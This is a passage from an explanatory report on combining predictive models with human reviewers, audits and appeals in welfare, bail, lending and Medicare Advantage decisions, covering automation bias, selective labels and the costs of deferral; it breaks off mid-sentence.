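Letting the model decide the whole band costs 400,000 dollars, so if reviewers give in to the model more than a third of the time, the institution would do better without them. Reviewers who gave in mainly when the model was right would do better than the figures in the table. But there is evidence of the opposite. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

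Some people show algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where a person could in principle know the right answer, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster makes mistakes. Complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, and both are common in welfare offices and courts.

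*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

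One of the experiments they cite used the same interface and an equally accurate model for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This would explain why reviewers need expertise both to make the decision and to know when to override.

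Across the experiments, showing neither the AI's confidence nor an explanation made a detectable difference to the results. This suggests yellow flags may not help, although a warning that appears on only a few files might attract more attention than a routine confidence figure.

The meta-analysis is less discouraging about deferral. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps. People added most on tasks where they were more accurate than the AI, and deferral is meant to send them cases where they have that advantage. However, nobody has shown that this finding about whole tasks also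 holds for selected cases within one task.

### Reviewers with information of their own

Child-protection workers provide some of the best evidence that review can catch a model's mistakes. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk-scoring tool for the workers who answer its child-welfare hotline and decide which calls to investigate. The tool used administrative records to estimate whether a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another call, and displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

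The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so workers had been seeing wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those on the workers' screens. Workers followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the underlying records, so they had grounds for doubting a score that did not fit the case.

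Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, so the fault was a fairly mild test. Workers can also notice a faulty input more easily than a missing fact, because false zeros conflict with records they can check.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly chose the households for which teams could consult a risk score, and the rest formed the control group. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

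The workers knew that the tool used a family's history with child welfare but not the current allegation. A team member read the full allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score. Training before the trial included examples of children whose scores would be misleading. A child with no history gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. The team should not investigate a new report that does not describe abuse or neglect, even if the child's long history produces a high score.

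Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, which neither the tool nor the teams had used. For children whose teams had access to the score, an index of harm combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, although that result alone could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index fell by 60%.

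The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the control group, and investigators found injuries more often in the children they visited. Among children who had the highest score, 20, and were not investigated, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control-group average when teams worked without the tool, and only 0.1 above it when they had the tool.

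The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complex cases, which were those where the team's notes contained words such as "unclear" or "unknown", the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital for a reason linked to maltreatment. Teams also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, workers no longer had to piece together a family's history and could give more attention to the current allegation.

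They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the estimates put teams with access to the score slightly ahead of this rule, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

This trial supports the unusual choice to give the model only part of the available information and tell reviewers which part. Workers who know that a score contains nothing about today's allegation know what they have to add. But the trial did not vary the tool's inputs, the reading order or the use of teams, so its results don't show which of these mattered. Benefits looked somewhat greater in larger teams, but this difference too could be due to chance.

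### Ignoring a score and correcting it

A reviewer can also protect people from a model's arbitrary errors by giving its score little weight. In an experiment with 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university, Lee and colleagues tested how much a score mattered. They built two models that gave each applicant a decile score from 1 to 10. The models had nearly equal accuracy, but one was trained on one year of past applicants and the other on two. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

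This use of predictive multiplicity solves an ethical problem, because the researchers never had to show officers a score they knew to be worse. The models gave different deciles to 73.2% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 deciles. For the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The effect did not consistently grow with the gap between the scores.

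The experiment rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still change a typical applicant's chance by about a quarter.

Lee and colleagues suggest that officers may have paid little attention to the score, or may have used it but disregarded small differences; they could not tell which from their data. The officers also had recommendation letters and school reports that the models lacked, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cutoff. An office that treated the same score as a recommendation might see a larger effect.

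The result is only partly reassuring for exceptions. An applicant whom one model happened to underrate was not much worse off, but the result would be the same if officers never looked at the score, or if they overlooked every unusual applicant regardless of the score. The experiment measured whether decisions changed with the score, not whether they were right, and admissions has no agreed standard for judging that.

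Judges, too, often give scores little weight. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence on when those overrides help.

### Telling good overrides from bad ones

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) provide the most detailed evidence on this question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

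A simple count of mistakes would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so see more misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores. The judge had detained some of those 80, so their outcomes were missing. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so other judges had released similar people, and the researchers used those people's outcomes to estimate the missing ones.

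On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Counting overrides would not identify the better judges, because better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records. The two groups also had similar experience and politics, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To find out why the better judges did better, the researchers trained a new algorithm to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so they must have benefited from facts it lacked.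 The worse judges did less well than their imitation, which means their use of such facts mostly added noise.

In a survey, the worse judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. Both groups had access to information that the algorithm did not use, so access alone is not enough. Reviewers also need to know which information predicts the outcome.

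The judges worked under very different conditions from the Colorado teams. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and included no questions to the defendant. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and signs of mental illness. But if the report left out a fact that would have changed the decision, the defendant had almost no opportunity to supply it.

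An institution could use the same method to find its best reviewers if it assigned cases to them at random and recorded the outcomes. Each reviewer would need to have handled many cases; Angelova and colleagues excluded judges with fewer than 100. The institution could then send likely exceptions to the reviewers whose overrides were accurate and limit the discretion of the rest.

### Feedback on outcomes

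Reviewers can learn which facts matter only if they find out how cases end, but a bail judge gets feedback only on the people she releases. Such partial feedback can make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Although the event gave almost no information about the risk posed by other defendants, the worse judges then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct at a given release rate. A graph in the NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows their release rate falling by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way.

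Reviewers would probably learn more from regular summaries of many outcomes than from memorable single cases. A benefits office could tell each reviewer what share of her overrides turned out to be right, counting overrides of recommendations both to grant and to deny. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts outside the algorithm, such as a defendant's financial resources when setting bail. But none of these field studies varied the feedback reviewers received, so its effect on how well they recognise exceptions remains untested.

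### Time and the power to decide otherwise

A reviewer who recognises an exception may still follow the model if disagreeing is slow or risky for her. Allegheny County's workers still overrode wrong scores under its approval rule, but the rule added a step only when they wanted to close a high-risk call. In the bail study, pretrial officers could recommend overriding the algorithm if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases and nearly always asked for a harsher decision, so they rarely helped defendants who were exceptions because they were safer than their scores suggested.

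Public scrutiny can also make reviewers more likely to follow an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. Detaining someone on the algorithm's advice is easier to defend in a campaign than releasing someone against it. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias, and they expected this to matter for elected judges.

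Reviewers with broad authority to override a score can use it to widen disparities as well as to soften a rule. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a bail reform in Kentucky that introduced risk scores to increase releases. Judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities grew and the total number of releases did not ultimately rise. In Virginia, strict use of a sentencing score would have lengthened sentences for young people, but judges reduced this effect by systematically departing from the score.

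An institution can avoid making it easier to agree with the model than to disagree. If reviewers have to justify only their disagreements, agreeing saves them work on every file. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether the system intervened, and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. They expect required reasons to be the strongest protection against automatic approval, but say researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. Writing reasons takes time, so the institution has to give each reviewer fewer files. Otherwise the requirement adds to the time pressure that makes people rely on the model.

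## Catching confident mistakes through audits and appeals

Human review helps only the people whose cases reach a reviewer. In the running example, even if reviewers took every case in bands B and C, the model would still decide the 7,000 cases in band A and get 210 of them wrong. The model is confident in all 7,000 decisions, so none of them is flagged for review. An institution can find some of these mistakes by auditing a random sample of confident decisions, and others through appeals from the people affected.

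### Random audits

In a random audit, the institution draws a random sample of the cases the model decided with confidence. Auditors decide each case again without seeing the model's score or the original decision. The share of sampled decisions that prove wrong estimates the error rate among all the model's confident decisions.

An audit of 300 people from band A should find about 9 errors, because the model is wrong about 3% of the band. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%, or roughly 100 to 390 people in the band. If the audit found no errors at all, the institution could say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only one time in twenty:

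(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without an error. The limit hardly depends on the size of the band, so a sample of 300 gives almost the same limit for 700,000 people as for 7,000.

These figures assume that auditors are always right, but ordinary reviewers make mistakes. In band A, they are wrong 5% of the time, more often than the model. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a single reviewer would disagree with the model on 23 of the 300 people and be right on only 8 or 9 of those. An institution that counted every disagreement as a model error would report an error rate of 7.7%. It should instead have a panel or a specialist review the 23 disputed cases.

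Auditors also need more information than the original file contains. In the admissions example, an auditor who saw only majors and grades would confirm all 100 rejections, including the ten wrong ones. For at least part of the sample, someone has to contact the people concerned and ask what the form left out.

A random sample may contain too few of the decisions that do the most harm. If 1,000 of the 7,000 people in band A were refused, a sample of 300 would include about 43 refusals, and finding no errors among them would only show that fewer than about 7% of refusals were wrongful. The institution can instead sample 150 refusals and 150 approvals, then weight the results by the size of each group.

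In Medicare Advantage, for example, private insurers cover Americans who are eligible for the public Medicare programme, and they require prior authorisation (approval in advance) for some treatments. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the inspector general of the US health department, examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians read the medical records for some. The report estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* puts this at 1,631 requests that week, or nearly 85,000 a year at the same rate.

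The audit also found that some insurers erred by applying criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said documents were missing when the patient's existing records were sufficient.

### When nobody can observe the right answer

Medicare's auditors could compare each request with written rules, but a lender's auditors cannot look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Rereading the applicant's file only produces another forecast. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) calls this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome.

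Testing a model only on the people it accepted can be badly misleading. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that tested its model this way. From the test, the lender would have expected 1.4% of the loans the model approved to go bad, but among new applicants the figure was 21%.

**Small random approvals.** A lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves 100 and 15 repay, it can estimate that about 15% of its refusals are wrong, with a confidence interval from 9% to 24%. At the running example's cost of $1,000 per error, the other 85 loans cost $85,000, and the defaults also hurt the borrowers. The lender can reduce this cost by giving applicants near the cutoff a 10% chance of approval and the rest a 1% chance, then counting each outcome 10 or 100 times, respectively, to compensate. Everyone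 still needs some chance of approval, because the lender can't learn whether a group would repay if it never lends to them. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) points out that a lender that rates one group as riskier lends to fewer people in that group and so learns less about them.

Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of randomly approved loans from the lender Monedo, which let them test cheaper substitutes for random approval. One method repeatedly draws likely outcomes for refused applicants from an existing score and averages the results. It cut the typical error in estimating the model's AUROC from 0.12 to 0.01. Guessing outcomes to train a better model helped much less, raising AUROC from 0.798 to 0.817 at best. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668.

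A court would find it harder to justify releasing defendants by lottery, but it can compare lenient and strict judges who are randomly assigned similar defendants, as Angelova and colleagues did.

| Judge | Released | Missed court | Detained, outcome unknown | Possible number who would miss court if all were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 6 | 40 | 6 to 46 |
| Lenient | 90 | 18 | 10 | 18 to 28 |

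Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the lenient judge's results narrow the range for the strict judge's defendants to between 18% and 28%. An exact figure requires a strong assumption, roughly that the extra people a lenient judge releases are as risky on average as everyone else with the same record. The lenient judge released 30 more people and saw 12 more missed hearings, which under this assumption would imply a rate of 40% for all defendants. The table rules out that rate, so the assumption must be false, evidently because the strict judge released the safest people first.

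Chen, Li and Mao calculate such ranges for cases where the assumption fails. Without further assumptions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also reports only partial answers when the judge may have seen facts that the algorithm lacked. If an institution finds the range too wide, it can pay to observe more outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks the missing outcomes by how much observing each one would narrow the range relative to its cost.

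**Expert guesses.** *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tests models on patients whose neurological recovery nobody could observe, using experts' guesses about what would have happened to them. It reports these results separately from those for patients with known outcomes. Guesses are less reliable for exceptions, because experts may misjudge the same people the model does. An earlier method that Chen, Li and Mao describe is even riskier. When several decision-makers consistently reject a kind of case, the method records the missing outcomes as bad, so the data would show a person they all misjudged as correctly rejected.

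### Appeals

An auditor has to search for exceptions, but a person who appeals comes forward herself. She often knows the fact missing from her file and has a reason to report it. Appeals can also correct a decision while it still matters to her.

Appeals catch only some mistakes, because people appeal refusals but hardly anyone complains about a loan or benefit they should not have received. If 60 of the 210 errors in band A were wrongful refusals and 150 were wrongful approvals, appeals against refusals could correct at most 60. Refused applicants must also know they can appeal, have the time and documents to do it, and not fear the consequences. A welfare claimant, for example, may worry that an appeal will draw attention to her other benefits.

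Few people appeal denials in Medicare Advantage. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they appealed. Appeals changed about 9% of all denials, and about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

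The newest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They cover only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so the lower overturn rate does not necessarily mean anything changed. The rest of the table comes from inspector general data on care after a hospital stay, reported in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

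| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All insurers, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Six large insurers, non-urgent, 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% |

The overturn rate on appeal may overstate the error rate for all denials. In 2019, insurers overturned more than eight in ten appealed denials, but the random audit found that only 13% of the denied requests it sampled met the coverage rules. Applying the 2024 overturn rate to the denials that nobody appealed that year would imply about 2.9 million mistakes, an estimate that may be too high.

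Several things could explain the gap. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An appeal may also supply a document that the first request lacked, in which case the original denial was reasonable given the file. KFF notes that if an insurer upholds a denial, the case moves to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. Some insurers may reverse denials to avoid that. Still, an overturn rate of 95% for nursing facilities is hard to explain without many wrong denials, and HHS OIG is concerned about the patients who never appealed.

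None of these figures separates denials that involved an algorithm from the rest. The clearest link to an algorithm is naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processed half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's data. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. The company also makes nH Predict, a tool that uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient will need. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom naviHealth projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

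NaviHealth told the journalists Ross and Herman that it uses the tool as a guide to patients' needs, not to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealthcare's documents and public statements indicate that only human reviewers could issue final denials. But software can still influence those denials. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff, the denial rate rose. According to internal minutes, this was because of evidence that earlier reviews had missed. The overturn rates therefore reflect the combined work of people and software, and can't be used to determine a model's error rate.

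### Contesting a decision without proving an error

A Medicare patient can argue that her request met the rules, but a defendant in jail cannot prove that she would have come to court. English school-admission appeals allow both kinds of argument. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) describes some that correct a mistake in applying the rules and others that ask a panel to weigh a child's circumstances. In a small survey of people with experience of these panels, 22 thought the appeal in one scenario was likely to succeed and 46 found it hard to say.

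Cen and Raghavan propose a three-stage procedure, adapted from US employment discrimination law, for people who claim to be exceptions. It tests whether the decision maker took proper care, so neither side has to establish what would have happened.

1. The person shows that the decision maker failed in a duty it had before deciding. It had to assess the potential harm, justify how far the policy took individual circumstances into account, and allow properly for uncertainty.
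2. The decision maker can reply that it could not have changed the decision without significant resources or disproportionate harm to others.
3. The person can answer with another procedure that would have met those duties better without such costs.

An applicant who earns cash and cannot show a steady income on a bank statement could argue that the lender's policy treated a missing record as a sign of risk and did not account for how little information it had about her. The lender might answer that interviewing all 10,000 applicants would cost too much. She could then propose that the lender accept a letter from a customer, but only from applicants without regular bank deposits. If she wins, she has shown that the lender's procedure was unfit for her, though she might still have defaulted.

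The procedure would give plaintiffs an alternative to arguing about average accuracy, which usually favours the institution. Cen and Raghavan discuss Eric Loomis, who challenged the use of a risk score in his Wisconsin sentencing. The court replied in part that he could have denied or explained the information behind the score. Cen and Raghavan object that this placed an enormous burden on him, because he would have needed to verify the training data. Their proposal is separate from existing statutory rights to human review, but an institution could adopt the stages voluntarily. It would have to keep each decision's inputs, confidence estimate and reasons, because the first stage depends on them.

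### Returning the results to the model

Correcting a wrong decision helps the person it affected, but to help others like her, the institution has to record why the decision was wrong and choose a suitable change.

| What the audit or appeal found | Suitable change |
|---|---|
| A software fault or wrong data | Fix it and reopen every decision it affected |
| A relevant fact that everyone could report | Add a question to the form, then retrain when outcomes are available |
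| A recognisable circumstance with too few past cases to learn from | Send everyone in that circumstance to a reviewer |
| A fact peculiar to one person | Correct the decision and leave the policy alone |

Suppose four of the nine errors in the band A audit involve people who had just changed jobs. The lender could review everyone who recently changed jobs, however confident the model is. But four cases might be a coincidence, so it should first audit more people who have changed jobs.

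Changes recommended after an audit can take years. After the 2019 audit, HHS OIG recommended clearer guidance on insurers' own criteria, updated audit protocols and steps to prevent processing errors. It recorded all three as implemented between September 2023 and July 2025.

Retraining carries the greatest risk of bias. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an extreme case where a deployed model accepts only one type of person, all of whom turn out well. Retraining on those records can only confirm the model. Adding successful appeals brings in some refused people, but they are not typical of the rest. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 50 of 500 salaried applicants and 50 of 500 applicants paid in cash. Among those wrongly refused, 40% of the salaried applicants appeal and win, compared with 10% of those paid in cash.

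| Group | Refused | Wrongly refused | Successful appeals | Apparent rate of wrongful refusal | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 500 | 50 | 20 | 4% | 10% |
| Cash earners | 500 | 50 | 5 | 1% | 10% |

If the lender treats every other refusal as correct, the new model will learn to rate cash earners as worse risks than salaried applicants with similar files, even though the old model was equally wrong about both. Future cash earners will then find it even harder to get a loan, and some may stop applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) analyses a similar effect, in which a classifier's accuracy for a group influences whether its members find applying worthwhile, and so which people the classifier later assesses.

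A random audit helps correct this because the institution knows each person's chance of selection. Each of the 300 audited people in band A represents about 23 others, so their records can be given that weight in training. The audit can also show how often wrongly refused people in each group appeal. The lender could then count each salaried appellant two and a half times and each cash earner who appeals ten times, which restores 50 in both groups. This weighting still fails for people who would never appeal and differ from those who do. Once the audited cases have been used for training, the institution needs a fresh sample to test the new model.

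Using past appeals to predict future ones can favor patients who are likely to appeal. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to end in an appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. The Senate subcommittee's staff observed that this might focus the company's efforts on those patients rather than on wrongful denials generally. The patients least able to appeal would then gain nothing, and the overturn rate would fall even if their denials were wrong just as often.

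### Who gets an exception written into the rules

An institution can also add exceptions to its rules based on what it learns from reviewed cases. Kiviat, Greene and Yoon studied such exceptions in tenant screening, interviewing 88 people involved in leasing decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Landlords who judged applicants case by case could ask about a missed payment and accept a good explanation, while those who used algorithms had to specify exceptions in advance for whole categories of people.

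Both kinds of landlord were more forgiving when they thought an applicant was not at fault or had reformed, or that the problem was unrelated to being a tenant. But as Jotwell explains, the designers of algorithmic rules had to imagine applicants' circumstances, and they drew on familiar stories. They often excused medical debt and student loans but not past evictions, because a rule that spared blameless tenants would also have spared the worst ones. They could also make exceptions only for categories the screening data distinguished.

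Exceptions coded into a policy favour people whose misfortune is common and well understood. Someone evicted because a flatmate kept the rent money has a good explanation, but the landlord's data has no column to record it. To find such people, a landlord could contact a random sample of applicants rejected because of a past eviction and ask what happened. If many had convincing explanations, the landlord could send applicants with evictions to a person who can hear their explanations, and keep the automatic rule for everyone else.

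## Counting the effect on accuracy and cost

A landlord who has a person review applicants with past evictions must pay for that person's time, as a lender must pay its reviewers. In the running example, an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $100. The table totals the results of each way of using reviewers.

| Cases that reviewers decide | Reviews | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
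|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 910 | 910,000 dollars | 0 | 910,000 dollars |
| Band C | 1,000 | 760 | 760,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars | 860,000 dollars |
| Bands B and C | 3,000 | 700 | 700,000 dollars | 300,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |
| All | 10,000 | 840 | 840,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,840,000 dollars |

Reviewing bands B and C gives the fewest errors, but reviewing only band C is cheapest. Reviewing band C prevents 150 errors at about 667 dollars each. Adding band B prevents another 60 at about 3,333 dollars each, which is more than an error costs. The cheapest option depends on how much an error costs. If an error cost less than 667 dollars, using no reviewers would be cheapest. If it cost 5,000 dollars, the figure used earlier for a wrongful denial, reviewing both bands would be cheapest, at 3.8 million dollars compared with 3.9 million for band C alone.

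Reviewing everyone instead of only bands B and C adds 7,000 reviews, which cost 700,000 dollars. It also adds 140 errors, because reviewers are less accurate than the model in band A. An institution that promises a human decision in every case may therefore spend more and make more errors.

Deferring band C to reviewers costs less than letting the model decide it only if the reviewers are wrong about less than 30% of the band. The assumed error rate of 25% is close to that limit. To measure the actual rate to within five percentage points, the lender would have to check about 300 reviewed cases against the right answers.

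### Costs that the table leaves out

Deferring band C saves 50,000 dollars, or 50 dollars per reviewed case, compared with using no reviewers. Several costs not included in the table could cancel out this small saving.

Delay is the most obvious cost. If each day of waiting costs an applicant 10 dollars, a five-day review costs them 50 dollars, which cancels the saving. Waiting is also much harder for some applicants than for others. The lender's accounts would not include this cost, because the applicant bears it.

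Building the system costs money too. The lender may have to train 101 models to measure self-consistency, or collect hundreds of decisions from each reviewer to train a router. The saving averages 5 dollars per applicant across all 10,000 applicants, so a 200,000-dollar project breaks even after 40,000 applicants.

Fatigue can also turn the saving into a loss. If tired reviewers are wrong about 35% of band C, as in the earlier example of a long shift, the band costs 450,000 dollars, 50,000 more than with the model's decisions.

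Finally, deferral gives reviewers only hard cases, which take longer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports reading times for German radiologists who read breast X-rays with AI software. The median was 16 seconds for images the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those where it had made no prediction, and 99 seconds for those it had rated highly suspicious. If the lender's 100 dollars is an average over all files, a review in band C probably costs more, and at 150 dollars the saving disappears.

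Seeing only hard cases may change reviewers' judgment as well as their speed. Without ordinary files for comparison, their error rate may differ from the one measured on mixed files. The lender could add some randomly chosen band A files to the queue, and those reviews would also serve as the random audit of confident decisions.

### When the queue is long

The table assumes that a reviewer is always free. In practice, deferred cases often wait in a queue, and each new one can delay those behind it. An extra case makes the queue one case longer until it next empties. If waiting costs 10 dollars per case per day, the extra case adds 10 dollars for each day until then. This adds to the price of review, so a reviewer has to improve accuracy by more to justify deferring a case.

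| Days until the queue next empties | Waiting cost of one more file | Smallest reduction in the chance of error that justifies review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 percentage points |
| 5 | 50 dollars | 15 points |
| 10 | 100 dollars | 20 points |
| 20 | 200 dollars | 30 points |

Reviewers reduce the chance of error in band C by 15 points on average. When the queue will take more than five days to empty, the lender should let the model decide typical band C cases. It should still defer band C cases in which a reviewer reduces the chance of error by much more than average.

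Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a language model that shares a queue of experts. Cases arrive one at a time, each with the model's answer and a confidence level. The cost at each step is

holding cost × cases in the queue + review cost (if the system defers) + error cost (if it uses a wrong answer)

The system should defer a case when

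error cost × chance that the model is wrong > review cost + expected increase in future costs from a longer queue

The last term grows with the queue, so the system defers fewer cases when experts are busy. In the experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per step. The experts finish a case in 35% of steps, and the queue holds at most eight cases. For the last case to arrive, these numbers imply that the system should defer if the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below 69% with an empty queue, 44% with three cases waiting or 9% with seven. The cutoffs can be lower if more cases are on the way, because a deferred case also delays them, and they are higher if the experts work faster.

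This calculation assumes that experts are always right. If reviewers can make mistakes, it must use the difference between the model's error rate and theirs instead of the chance that the model is wrong, as in the deferral rule.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it receives the correct answer only for cases an expert has reviewed. If the model happens to be right on the first few reviewed cases at one level, a system that uses their average as its estimate stops deferring at that level. It then gets no further evidence there and may never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautiously low estimate of accuracy until more reviews have come in. Their system therefore explores by sending extra cases to experts rather than by making random decisions.

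The researchers tested the method in simulated queues, using two small Qwen language models on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions. They measured confidence by the agreement among 20 answers to the same question. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. The researchers then measured each policy's excess cost relative to an ideal policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. On the medical questions, a policy that treated the agreement rate as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much excess cost as the best version of their method. That version had the lowest excess cost in all six combinations of model and question set.

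A moving cutoff reduces waiting but increases errors. If the lender decides 200 band C cases automatically in a busy month, it should expect about 30 more errors than if reviewers had decided them. The cutoff can also treat identical files differently, as can a policy that allows for fatigue. An institution that uses a moving cutoff should record which cases it would have deferred if the queue had been empty, so that it can count them and decide whether to hire another reviewer.

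### A limited number of overrides

Reviewers may also be limited in how many overrides they can make, for example because the better programme has few places or a manager tolerates only occasional departures from the recommendation. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, ask how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides.

In their model, two households arrive in each period and there is one place to give. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can override the rule to give it the place. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits, or zero if the default choice is the better one. The caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods.

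Using an override now means not having it later. Let V(τ, k) be the best expected total welfare with τ periods and k overrides left. The caseworker should override when

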